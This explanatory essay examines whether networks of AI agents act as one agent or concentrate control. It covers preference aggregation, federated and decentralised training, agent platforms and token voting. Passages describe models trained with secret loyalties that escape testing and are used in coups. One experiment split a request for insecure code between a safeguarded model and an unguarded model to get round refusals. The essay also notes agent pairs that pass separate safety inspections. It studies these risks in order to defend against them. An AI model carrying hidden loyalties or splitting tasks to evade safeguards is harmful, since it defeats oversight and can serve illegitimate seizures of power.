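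A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group does this and that the group as a whole does it too, with the same probabilities. He also assumed that the group never overrides its members when they agree: if they are all indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if they all prefer one, the group prefers it. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

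*U*(group) = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*

Here *u*₁ is the first member's utility and *w*₁ is the weight the group gives it. Adding a constant to the sum changes no decision.

North and South are the two hospitals that both want the last available intensive-care team. Their agents can send the team to one hospital, share it between the two, or leave it unused. Suppose the group values sending the team to North at 6 and to South at 4.

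| Option | Utility to North's agent | Utility to South's agent | Utility to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team goes to North | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Team goes to South | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hospitals share the team | 8 | 6 | ? |
| Nobody uses the team | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group's earlier choices also fix the value it must give to sharing. Consider a coin toss between sharing the team and leaving it unused, which is worth 4 on average to North's agent and 3 to South's. A lottery that sends the team to North with a probability of 40%, to South with a probability of 30%, and otherwise to nobody is also worth 4 to North's agent and 3 to South's. Both agents are indifferent between the coin toss and the lottery, so the group must be as well. The lottery is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.6 to the group, so the coin toss must also be worth 3.6. Since an unused team is worth 0, sharing must be worth twice as much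 as the coin toss, or 7.2.

The weighted sum gives the same result. The first two rows of the table imply weights of 0.6 for North and 0.4 for South, and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. The group shares the team. An observer who knew the weights and the two agents' utilities could predict this and every other decision, so the pair would count as a collective agent. It would not be a hive mind, because North's agent would still rather have the team to itself.

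The theorem doesn't specify the weights. If North had a weight of 0.9 and South 0.1, sending the team to North would be worth 9 and sharing it only 7.8, so North would get the team. A group can therefore be one agent in Harsanyi's sense while acting almost entirely for one member, so who sets the weights, and how, is a question about power.

Harsanyi also assumed that the group maximises expected utility, and did not show that groups come to do so. People usually argue that they will because inconsistent groups lose out. If a group would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, a trader could take its money again and again. That gives the group a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it might be able to avoid them without becoming a single maximiser.

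### Members with different beliefs

The theorem can fail if the members disagree about the facts. Suppose North's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that flu will peak early this winter, and South's agent thinks the chance is 20%. They consider a bet in which South gives North staff time worth 10 points to each hospital if the peak is early, and North gives South the same if it is late. Each loses one point by arranging the bet. Each agent expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points, so both want to go ahead.

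Suppose the group gives both agents equal weight and uses a single probability of an early peak. Whatever that probability is, one hospital's gain cancels the other's loss, and only the cost of arranging the bet remains. The group would therefore reject a deal that both members want. Philippe Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) showed that this problem is general. When members differ in both values and beliefs, a group usually can't both respect their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility unless it follows one member.

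A group with fixed rules can serve members with different beliefs, but its priorities may change over time. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) considered a machine that acts for two people who expect different things to happen. They found that if neither person could do better under another arrangement without hurting the other, the machine gives more weight to the person whose predictions were better as evidence comes in. Both people accept what is in effect a bet at the outset because each expects to be right.

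How much this protects plurality depends on what the agents can share. Copies of one model that pool all their records may end up with nearly the same beliefs, and Harsanyi's conclusion would then apply more closely to them. Hospitals that must keep their admission records private are likely to go on disagreeing.

### Can a committee keep its vetoes?

A group might also avoid becoming one agent by acting only when all its members consent. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth examined the claim that any system which avoids wasting resources must behave as if it had one utility function. He pointed out that this claim assumes complete preferences, meaning that the system can rank any two options or call them equally good. A committee often can't do this if every member has a veto.

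Suppose the two hospitals' current plan is worth 5 points to each of them, and a bolder plan is worth 8 to North and 3 to South. South would veto a move to the bold plan, but if the hospitals had started with the bold plan, North would veto a move back. Now someone improves the current plan so that it is worth 6 to each. Both agents accept the improvement, but they still would not swap the bold plan for the improved one, or the reverse. No single utility function can describe this pattern. It would have to give two plans equal value whenever the group refuses to swap either for the other, so the bold plan would tie with both versions of the current plan. Those two versions would then have to tie with each other, but the group prefers the improved one.

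A committee of this kind doesn't waste resources cycling through the same options, because it makes only changes that leave no member worse off. But where it ends up depends on where it started. Wentworth's examples included markets, which can be hard to exploit even though no single utility function describes them. This is encouraging for a network of agents with different owners, because the network could behave sensibly without acquiring one goal.

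Wentworth later argued against his own conclusion. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell pointed out that members with vetoes may do better by agreeing in advance not to use them. Suppose the hospitals expect two proposals next month. Under one, North would gain 10 points and South would lose 2, and the other would do the reverse. Neither hospital gains anything if each agent vetoes the proposal that hurts its hospital, but each gains 8 if the agents promise now to accept both. Even if only one proposal will arrive, and each is equally likely, the promise gives each hospital an expected gain of 4. Both agents would therefore agree to it, and the pair would then treat these proposals as a single agent would if it weighted the two hospitals equally. As the members make more such agreements, fewer options remain unranked.

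But this only works if the promise is binding. If the first proposal to arrive favours North, South's agent has a reason to back out, or its hospital can replace it with an agent that never promised anything. The agents also need to roughly agree on the odds, or at least each think the deal is worthwhile.

Shulman had described one way for parties that distrust each other to keep such agreements. Two superorganisms could police a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could independently raise the alarm. Their messages would be short and public to prevent secret codes, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from taking secrets back to their own side. He thought larger versions of this arrangement could join many superorganisms into a "singleton", a single decision-making power for the whole world. Enforceable agreements might be enough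 to make the members act as one, even if they did not share values at the start.

Richard Ngo's *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) offers an alternative. He seeks a theory that describes agents at every scale, from the parts of one mind to companies and countries. In his idea of coalitional agency, a larger agent is a coalition whose members both cooperate and compete, and whose rules give them reasons to take part honestly. The idea is a research programme and does not yet have a theorem as exact as Harsanyi's.

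In the intensive-care team example, North's agent can gain by lying about how much sharing is worth to it. The group's value of 7.2 for sharing relied on the agent truthfully reporting 8. If it reports 3 instead, the group's total for sharing falls to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. Sending the whole team to North is still worth 6 to the group, so North gets the team and gains two points. Limiting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't prevent this, because the false report is within the scale. Copies with the same aim would have no reason to lie in this way, but agents with different owners often would.

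Voting does not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that any voting rule that has three or more possible results and leaves nothing to chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating its preferences. Payments can help in some cases. If the hospitals' agents bid for the team in a sealed auction, and the winner pays only the other's bid, each agent does best by bidding what the team is worth to its hospital. The agents could then settle who gets the team without adopting a common goal, although somebody would still have to run the auction.

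## The case that control gathers in a few hands

A few parties can keep power over AI agents even when work is spread over thousands of them, because shared work needs a model, machines to run it on and somewhere for the agents to meet, and few parties can provide these. For example, whoever runs an auction among agents decides who may bid, what is on offer and when the bidding closes. The auctioneer doesn't need to own the agents or know their private business to do this.

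Federated learning is the clearest example, because its designers set out to leave the data where it was.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google so that phones could help to train a model without uploading what their owners typed or photographed. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that turn its input into an output, until its errors on a set of examples become small. For the hundred hospitals, one round of federated averaging would go like this:

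1. The server picks some of the hospitals that are available.
2. It sends each of them the current model and a program for training it.
3. Each hospital trains the model on its own admission records, which changes the parameters.
4. Each hospital sends back the changed model but no records.
5. The server averages these models, giving each a weight equal to its hospital's share of the data. The average becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

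In symbols, the last step is

*w*(new) = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + … + (*nₖ*/*n*)*wₖ*

Here *w*₁ is the model that the first hospital returns, *n*₁ is the number of records it holds, and *n* is the total held by all *k* hospitals in the round. Suppose two hospitals take part, one with 900 records and one with 100. For one parameter, the first returns 0.2 and the second returns 1.0. The new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. The server does the same calculation for every other parameter.

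A plain average would have been 0.6. The formula has the form of Harsanyi's weighted sum, with models in place of utilities, and it raises the same question of who sets the weights. Weighting by number of records is meant to minimise the average error per patient. If the smaller hospital treats children, in whom flu behaves differently, the shared model will mostly suit adults. A designer who cared about the average error per hospital would weight the two equally.

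The participants also have to start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging them gave a bad model when they had started from different random parameters. When they had shared a starting point, the average made fewer errors on the full training set than either model did. So a hospital that wants to average its model with others' has to accept a common design and starting point, and somebody has to supply them.

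### What the server's operator still decides

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how phones train a shared model, a process their owners are not supposed to notice. Between 100,000 and 10 million devices may contribute to one model, usually over one to ten days, but the server selects only 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Rounds continue until the engineer monitoring the training stops them. The application's owner then tests the result and decides whether to release it and how fast.

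Small technical rules about which devices take part can have large effects. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. McMahan and colleagues remark that speakers of American and British English will probably plug in their phones at different times. A rule about charging could therefore unintentionally change whose English a keyboard learns. Servers may also drop slow devices once enough others have reported.

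The operator also chooses what to optimise. If it counts an empty bed as a worse mistake than a full ward, a hospital's forecast will come out lower than if it counts the full ward as worse, even with the same records. No hospital could correct this by training its copy more carefully, because the program it receives already defines what counts as an error.

The operator keeps these powers even when privacy improves. In a simple model that only counts words, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed, so engineers have developed ways for a server to learn only the sum of many updates. This limits what the operator knows about each participant, but the operator can still choose the participants, the purpose and the release date. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their method requires some trust in the server.

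Hospitals would have more bargaining power than phone owners. Avent and colleagues say a federation of organisations usually has 2 to 100 members, each identified to the server by name. A group that small could sign a contract and jointly appoint or dismiss the operator. But *Federated Learning for Healthcare Informatics* (2019) points out that the members would all have to agree on one central body, and that training would stop for everyone if that body failed. If each hospital can reject a new version after training and keep the old one, the operator has shaped the agents but can't change them at will, so it isn't a centre of control in the full sense.

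### Training without a server

Peer-to-peer training replaces the server with direct links between participants. Each participant trains its own copy for a while, then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours. There is no official version, though the copies gradually converge if the process works. If the hospitals with the values 0.2 and 1.0 averaged with each other equally, both would move to 0.6. They could instead agree to weight the average so that it gives 0.28, so participants still have to choose a rule even without a server.

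Avent and colleagues ask who would choose the model and the training method in such a network, and who would fix the model when it went wrong. It could still be a central authority, the participant who proposes the task, or the members through some procedure for reaching agreement. They also describe peer-to-peer methods designed to leave each participant with its own model instead of converging on one, though participants with similar data pull their models closer together. For the hospitals, this would preserve more differences than one shared forecast would. But without a trusted server, it is harder to spot a participant who sends bad updates.

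The largest recent attempt to open up training kept a gatekeeper for this reason. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained together over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join or leave, although the project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then shared a summary of its changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold.

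A validator, a program that checks contributions, scored these summaries by whether they reduced the model's errors on small samples of data. It gave a negative score to any participant whose changes helped more on random data than on that participant's assigned data, since that suggests copying. The best-scoring contributions went into the average. The software also scaled every contribution against the typical size, so that nobody could dominate a round by submitting a very large change. These rules limited each participant's influence well, but the participants had not written them. The project extended the training schedule when fewer people took part than expected, and later reduced the size of the training steps because progress had slowed.

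| | Federated averaging | Peer-to-peer training | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The operator | A central authority, a participant or the group | The project's developers |
| Whose updates count | Those of the participants the server selects | Those of each participant's neighbours | Those the validator scores highest |
| Who can use the result | Whoever the application's owner allows | Each participant has a copy | Anyone, under an open licence |

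The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays developers and contributors in its own token. A month after the report, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control while claiming to have given it up, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off token payments to Covenant's projects, taken away moderation rights and sold tokens to apply pressure. Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Press accounts of the two men's posts are not enough to establish who is right. But the dispute was about payments and permissions, and a network can centralise both even when its training is widely distributed.

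Other developers want no participant ever to hold the whole model. In *Agora* (2026), each machine trains one part of it, and a method from *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) is meant to prevent anyone from extracting the complete parameters from a machine. This would remove one centre of control, the company with the only copy. It would also prevent a dissatisfied hospital from taking the model and leaving. Members would depend on the network, and therefore on whoever can change its software.

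### Chips and models

How far community training can grow depends on chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest community runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the biggest commercial models. The computing power used in community runs was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took around 5 × 10²³ operations. That is within the range Epoch AI had given for the largest community runs, so the model's completion in 2026 did not close the gap.

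Slow connections no longer look like the main obstacle to training large models over the internet. At a typical home upload speed, the simplest method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but participants can now compress their updates to the model and share them rarely. Spreading a training run across eight sites instead of one still wastes about a third of the computing power, and by a naive extrapolation, using 10,000 sites would multiply the power needed by six. Finding enough chips is harder. Volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, at their peak supplied enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about a hundred days. Bitcoin's miners had equipment worth around $30 billion, enough to buy a data centre fit for today's largest models. Epoch AI concluded from such comparisons that community networks have room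 to grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

Computing power can be spread across many data centres and still belong to one company. In the same analysis, the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 2% of a worldwide stock of 15.7 million, but that figure doesn't show how widely ownership is spread. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would draw 10 gigawatts. Large developers could use such a design to get round local limits on electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore treats one company's run across several sites as a separate development from community training, although the two could look much the same on a map.

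Businesses also buy most of their models from a few suppliers. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of company spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because these are estimates and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Even so, with so much spending going to three companies, a hundred hospitals choosing independently would probably end up with three or four suppliers among them.

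A supplier that keeps its model's parameters private can update every customer's agent at once, raise the price or end the service. A hospital that runs the agent through an orchestrator also depends on that orchestrator, which can leave even a legally independent agent without work. It may be hard to tell from an organisation chart who controls the orchestrator, because a coordinator can emerge without being appointed, as one did among OpenAI's agents in July.

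### Registries, protocols and hubs

The hospital that needed its scanned forms read found the agents in Leeds and Porto through a directory. If the directory's operator removes the Porto agent or moves it to the bottom of the results, the agent loses its customers even though it works as well as before.

Protocols, the rules for how agents exchange messages and make agreements, give a related kind of power to whoever decides what goes into the next version and who gets access first. This is true even though a published protocol is hard to take back. *What can we learn from a billion agents?*, a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, warns of "protocol privilege", in which people with better coordination tools gain in ways that harm those without them. For example, hospitals with early access to a faster booking protocol could reserve every spare intensive-care team before other hospitals had sent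 a request.

Even designers who want to avoid a centre struggle to do without privileged members. Singh and colleagues want a network with no coordinator, but to stop participants who send in false data or take without contributing, they propose that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules. This could work without concentrating control if the super-nodes have different owners and the other members can dismiss them. If only a few companies can afford to run one, those companies would hold much of the power that a coordinator would have had.

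A network can develop hubs even if nobody designs them. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, gave a simple explanation. Suppose newcomers arrive one at a time, and each links to a few existing members. A member with six links is three times as likely to attract the newcomer as a member with two. An early lead then feeds itself. In their model, a member's expected number of links is proportional to

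√(*t*/*s*)

where *t* is the current size of the network and *s* was its size when the member joined. In a network of a million agents, the hundredth to join would have about ten times as many links as the ten-thousandth, although the two are equally good. When Barabási and Albert removed the preference for well-linked members, hubs of this size no longer appeared.

The argument depends on whether agents will share people's preference for well-known services. A person who needs a document reader may take the first well-known one, while an agent could compare a thousand in seconds. That would weaken the tendency for control to concentrate. But the agent needs evidence of quality, and the most popular document reader has the longest record of completed jobs. A good newcomer with no record might have to work at a loss until it had one.

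Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened early in 2026, offers a first look at whether control gathers in a few hands. More than 770,000 agents registered, but only about 90,700, or 12%, were active in the first three weeks, according to figures that Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, takes from another study. Ruan works for a foundation that promotes its own blockchain system for governing agents. De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity were heavy-tailed, as on human social media, with a few agents and posts accounting for a disproportionate share. Neither result measures influence directly, because a popular post may not change what any other agent does.

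Moltbook's agents belonged to far fewer people than the number of accounts suggests. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz (2026) reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. It also found that outsiders could write to the database and alter posts, so one intruder could have changed what every agent on the site read. News outlets reported in March 2026 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had bought Moltbook. The purchase would give Meta the register of agents and the power to rank their posts, but not the agents themselves. Meta could not stop most of them from running, because other people choose the models and machines they run on.

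### Votes by the token

Self-governing networks can't easily give each agent one vote, because an owner could register a thousand copies overnight. Many blockchain organisations therefore give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, which cost money. Suppose 99 hospitals hold one token each and their software supplier holds 100. The supplier is only one of a hundred participants in the discussion, but it wins every vote because it holds more than half the tokens.

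The analysis company Chainalysis (2022) studied ten large organisations of this kind in *Dissecting the DAO* and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. That figure may overstate the concentration when an account belongs to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers, and understate it when one person spreads tokens over many accounts. Large holders also don't always use their votes. Still, although selling votes solves the problem of fake members, it gives control to the richest members. An AI company that earns tokens for its agents' work could use those tokens to buy more influence over the rules for future work.

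### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a more serious danger than customers depending on a supplier. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do all these jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to that leader, and would no longer need broad cooperation.

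Suppose a health minister orders the hundred hospitals to hide deaths from flu before an election, and each hospital's administrator has a 5% chance of refusing and telling the press. If they decide independently, the chance that all hundred comply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose copies of one model do the administrators' work, and the minister can change their instructions. If the copies all respond alike, and the model has the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all hundred comply rises to 95%, because the hundred agents are in effect making one decision instead of a hundred separate ones.

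But a model that its developers had trained to refuse such orders reliably would refuse them in all hundred hospitals, including those whose human administrators would have given in. This safeguard depends on who trains the model and whether anyone can check the result. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore worry about secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might train a model to obey him secretly, and that loyalty might go undetected in every test and remain when an army deploys the model. They also warn that a small group with exclusive access to the best systems for strategy, persuasion or hacking could use its lead to gain power step by step.

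The argument depends on strong assumptions. AI systems would have to replace people in nearly all the posts where refusal matters, including military ones, and the leader would have to get control of those systems before courts, rivals or the public reacted. Opponents might have capable AI too. But the agents would only have to take orders from the same source, not form a hive mind.

### Keeping the ability to leave

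The usual answer to these dangers is that a system has little control over people who can easily leave it. Open weights, which are model parameters that anyone may download, make leaving easier. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under an open licence, so people who already had a copy could keep using it whatever happened in a dispute over Bittensor. A hospital could run it on its own machines and decline every later update. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a small number of modern chips. Running a model costs much less than training one, so many organisations could run models even if only a few train them.

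Quality limits how far this goes. Lidin and colleagues compared their model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Theirs scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Matching a three-year-old model is an achievement for a group of strangers on the internet, but large companies also release open models, and some of those are far stronger. A hospital that relied on a company's open models would depend on that company's willingness to release the next one. The hospital could keep using the old version forever, though in an area such as computer security an old model may not be enough against opponents with a new one.

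A customer leaving a supplier also needs to take along whatever makes its agent useful. An agent that has worked in a hospital for two years has notes on its doctors, wards and past mistakes. If the supplier stores these in a format that only its own model can read, the hospital can in theory change suppliers, but the new agent would have to learn all this again. Open formats and protocols make switching easier. The right to export an agent's records also helps, provided the hospital occasionally tests that another agent can work with them.

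Competition between suppliers gives customers some bargaining power because they can threaten to leave. Menlo's estimates show a highly concentrated market, but suppliers' positions can change. OpenAI's share of company spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, so many customers were able to move, or at least to spend their new money elsewhere. Three competing suppliers can't easily overcharge a hospital that could switch next month. But they may all rely on the same chipmakers, in which case a failure at those chipmakers, or an order imposed on them, would affect all three suppliers.

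But people can't switch to another health ministry or army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and AI companies to share access to their strongest systems with more than one outside body. They also call for rules against misuse within the companies and audits for secret loyalties. In the flu example, using models from four suppliers would give the minister's order four chances to fail instead of one. That is still far fewer than a hundred, and it assumes the minister can't rewrite the instructions for all four.

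## When a group of agents counts as one agent

An investigator can look for a centre of control by asking who can change or stop the agents. It is harder to say what would show that the agents have become one actor, because a group has no single set of instructions to read.

### How a group comes to hold its own views

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can itself be an agent if it forms beliefs, has aims and can act on them. List argues in *Collective Wisdom* that a crowd of pedestrians does not qualify because it has no procedure for reaching a joint judgement. An expert panel or a court with several judges has such a procedure, which can be a vote, a set of rules for discussion or anything else that lets the group issue a joint report.

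Such a procedure can commit a group to something most of its members reject. Suppose the agents of three hospitals, North, South and East, must decide whether to pay for a shared emergency ward. They agree to pay if a flu surge is coming and the ward would be ready in time, and not otherwise.

| | Is a surge coming? | Would the ward be ready? | Pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's agent | Yes | No | No |
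| South's agent | No | Yes | No |
| East's agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The group decides by majority vote that a surge is coming and that the ward would be ready, yet it refuses to pay.

Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. In his main example, three judges must find a defendant liable if his negligence caused an injury and he owed the victim a duty of care. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had identified the problem in courts, and Pettit argues that it can arise in any group that reasons together from shared considerations.

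The three hospital agents can only become consistent as a group by overruling a majority on at least one question. If they decide based on their answers about the surge and the ward, they will pay even though two of the three are against it. If they still refuse to pay, they have to deny either that a surge is coming or that the ward would be ready, even though two of the three believe each claim. Pettit concludes that a group can't guarantee that it will both follow its members on every question and hold consistent views.

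Sometimes a group reaches a decision that every member opposes. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the protection, and the third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the plan. But two of the three accept each condition, so a chair who took a vote on each one would have to announce that the plan had passed.

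The votes can take place at different times. The hospital agents might vote on the surge in October and on the ward's readiness in November, each for its own reasons, and find in December that they have committed themselves to a ward that most of them oppose.

A group that keeps its decisions consistent can therefore hold a view that nobody could work out from the members' views on the same question alone. If North's agent had doubted the surge instead of the ward, two of the three agents would still have opposed paying. But most would then have expected no surge, so the same procedure would have led the group to refuse. Pettit doesn't infer collective consciousness from this. The group's view depends only on how the members vote and on the rule that combines their votes.

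A group can avoid the dilemma by acting only on unanimous votes, but it will then leave many pressing questions undecided. It can also adopt East's answer to every question, which makes it as consistent as East but puts East in control. A hundred copies that always agreed would never face the dilemma, but their joint view would just be the view each of them held. A group can have a separate view of its own only if its members differ.

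List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares organised groups with AI systems, since both can be non-human agents with goals, and asks whether people are always responsible for what such agents do. If the emergency ward turned out to be a waste of money, this would be a practical question, because two of the three agents had voted against it.

### What a group can do and what it aims at

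A group can have consistent views without having any goal beyond those its members gave it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities, which a group has although no member does, from emergent goals. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, but a single termite can't. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a system only if this helps to predict what the system does. Saying that a colony is trying to build a mound predicts its behaviour well, while saying the same of a single termite explains little.

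A group of AI systems can gain new capabilities without gaining a goal of its own. In one example, one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third makes new chemicals. Connected in a loop, the three might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. But somebody still has to choose what they look for, and they will look for a medicine if that person asks for one.

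They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to obtain insecure computer code from two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but had strict safeguards, while a version of Llama 2 was less capable but had its safeguards removed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave each model the part of the job it could do and wouldn't refuse, they succeeded 43% of the time. The researchers supplied the goal, so the pair didn't need one of its own. Genewein and colleagues' claim that groups of agents could lead to superintelligence is likewise only about capability.

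A goal could also emerge in a group whose members have only modest skills. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that are each programmed to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together shift users' political views in one direction. Agents that rely on one another might also act together to keep the group running, although none would do so alone. Both cases are hypothetical, and in early 2025 the researchers knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models. The closest examples were simple robots, inspired by termites, that build large structures without central direction.

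The political shift could also be a side effect that serves no goal. Blocking it is one way to find out. If the bots were pursuing a political result together, they would tend to find another way to reach it, whereas a side effect would probably stop.

### Predicting how a group responds to change

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a formal test that compares two models of the same system. The detailed model contains each agent, its options and its goal. The simple model replaces the group with one actor with one goal. A translation specifies which events and changes in the detailed model correspond to which in the simple one.

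Suppose somebody changes what hospitals earn for treating flu. A researcher could work out how all the agents respond and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. Or the researcher could translate the change first and work out how the single actor would respond. The group counts as a collective agent if both methods always give the same probabilities:

P_detailed(τ(*V*) after change *y*) = P_simple(*V*′ after change ω(*y*))

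Here *V* is what happens in the detailed model and *V*′ is what happens in the simple one. τ translates events, and ω translates changes. The equation has to hold for every change ω covers, and also when nothing is changed. The single actor must always choose whatever best serves its goal, given how everything else in the model behaves.

Their first example is the actor-critic method, a standard design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor tries only to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries only to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward.

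Suppose an actor chooses between two staffing plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of keeping a hospital's wards open, and plan B has an 80% chance. A reward is 90% likely if the wards stay open and 10% likely if they close. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 for plan A and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for plan B, so the actor picks B. Then a road closure keeps staff away and cuts plan B's chance to 30%. The critic lowers its prediction for B to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the actor switches to A.

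A single agent that wanted the reward itself would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds whatever the probabilities are, so the actor and critic together form an agent that seeks the reward. An established method for finding an AI system's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world (here, the wards). A safety inspector who examined them separately could therefore approve both and miss what the pair will do.

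Sharing a goal is not enough to pass the test. Suppose two agents with the same goal each choose between an old and a new booking system. Each scores one point if both choose the old system, two if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. A single actor making both choices would always pick the new system, but two separate agents can get stuck with the old one because neither gains by switching alone. When that happens, a model that treats the pair as a single actor makes the wrong prediction, so the pair doesn't count as one agent.

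The pair does pass if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that how agents reason about each other may be especially important for AI, since AI agents may meet copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

They also prove a result that rules out group agency under certain conditions:

- Each member follows a fixed rule, which it keeps however the rest of the system changes.
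- The simple model leaves out no detail that the group's decisions respond to.
- Every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one.

Under these conditions the group can't adapt how it decides to new circumstances, so it is not an agent in any useful sense. Suppose each of the hundred hospital agents raises its forecast by a tenth whenever its neighbours' forecasts rise. They will keep doing this whether accurate forecasts earn their hospitals money or lose it.

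The condition about missing detail prevents us from mistaking a fixed rule for adaptation. Suppose the agents of two hospitals, North and South, hire extra nurses only when North has many flu patients, but the simple model records only the combined number of patients. A high total leads to hiring while the outbreak is in North, but not after it moves to South. An observer who saw only the totals might think the group had adapted its policy, although the agents were still following their old rule.

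This result is more reassuring about swarms of simple programs with fixed rules than about networks of language-model agents, which can read about a new payment and change what they do.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

A group can also be more or less like one agent. To measure this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

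*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is pollution by the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and lost from the world's.

The researchers then lowered *a* for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new examples against a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

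They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments make honest reporting each citizen's best choice, as in the sealed auction where the winner pays the other hospital's bid. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen's preferences determine the level.

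| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is unsurprising because the citizens' total utility has the same form as the utility given to the country. This total is an equally weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, so a perfect translation exists and the network only has to find it. The median voting result is more informative because no such formula guarantees a good fit.

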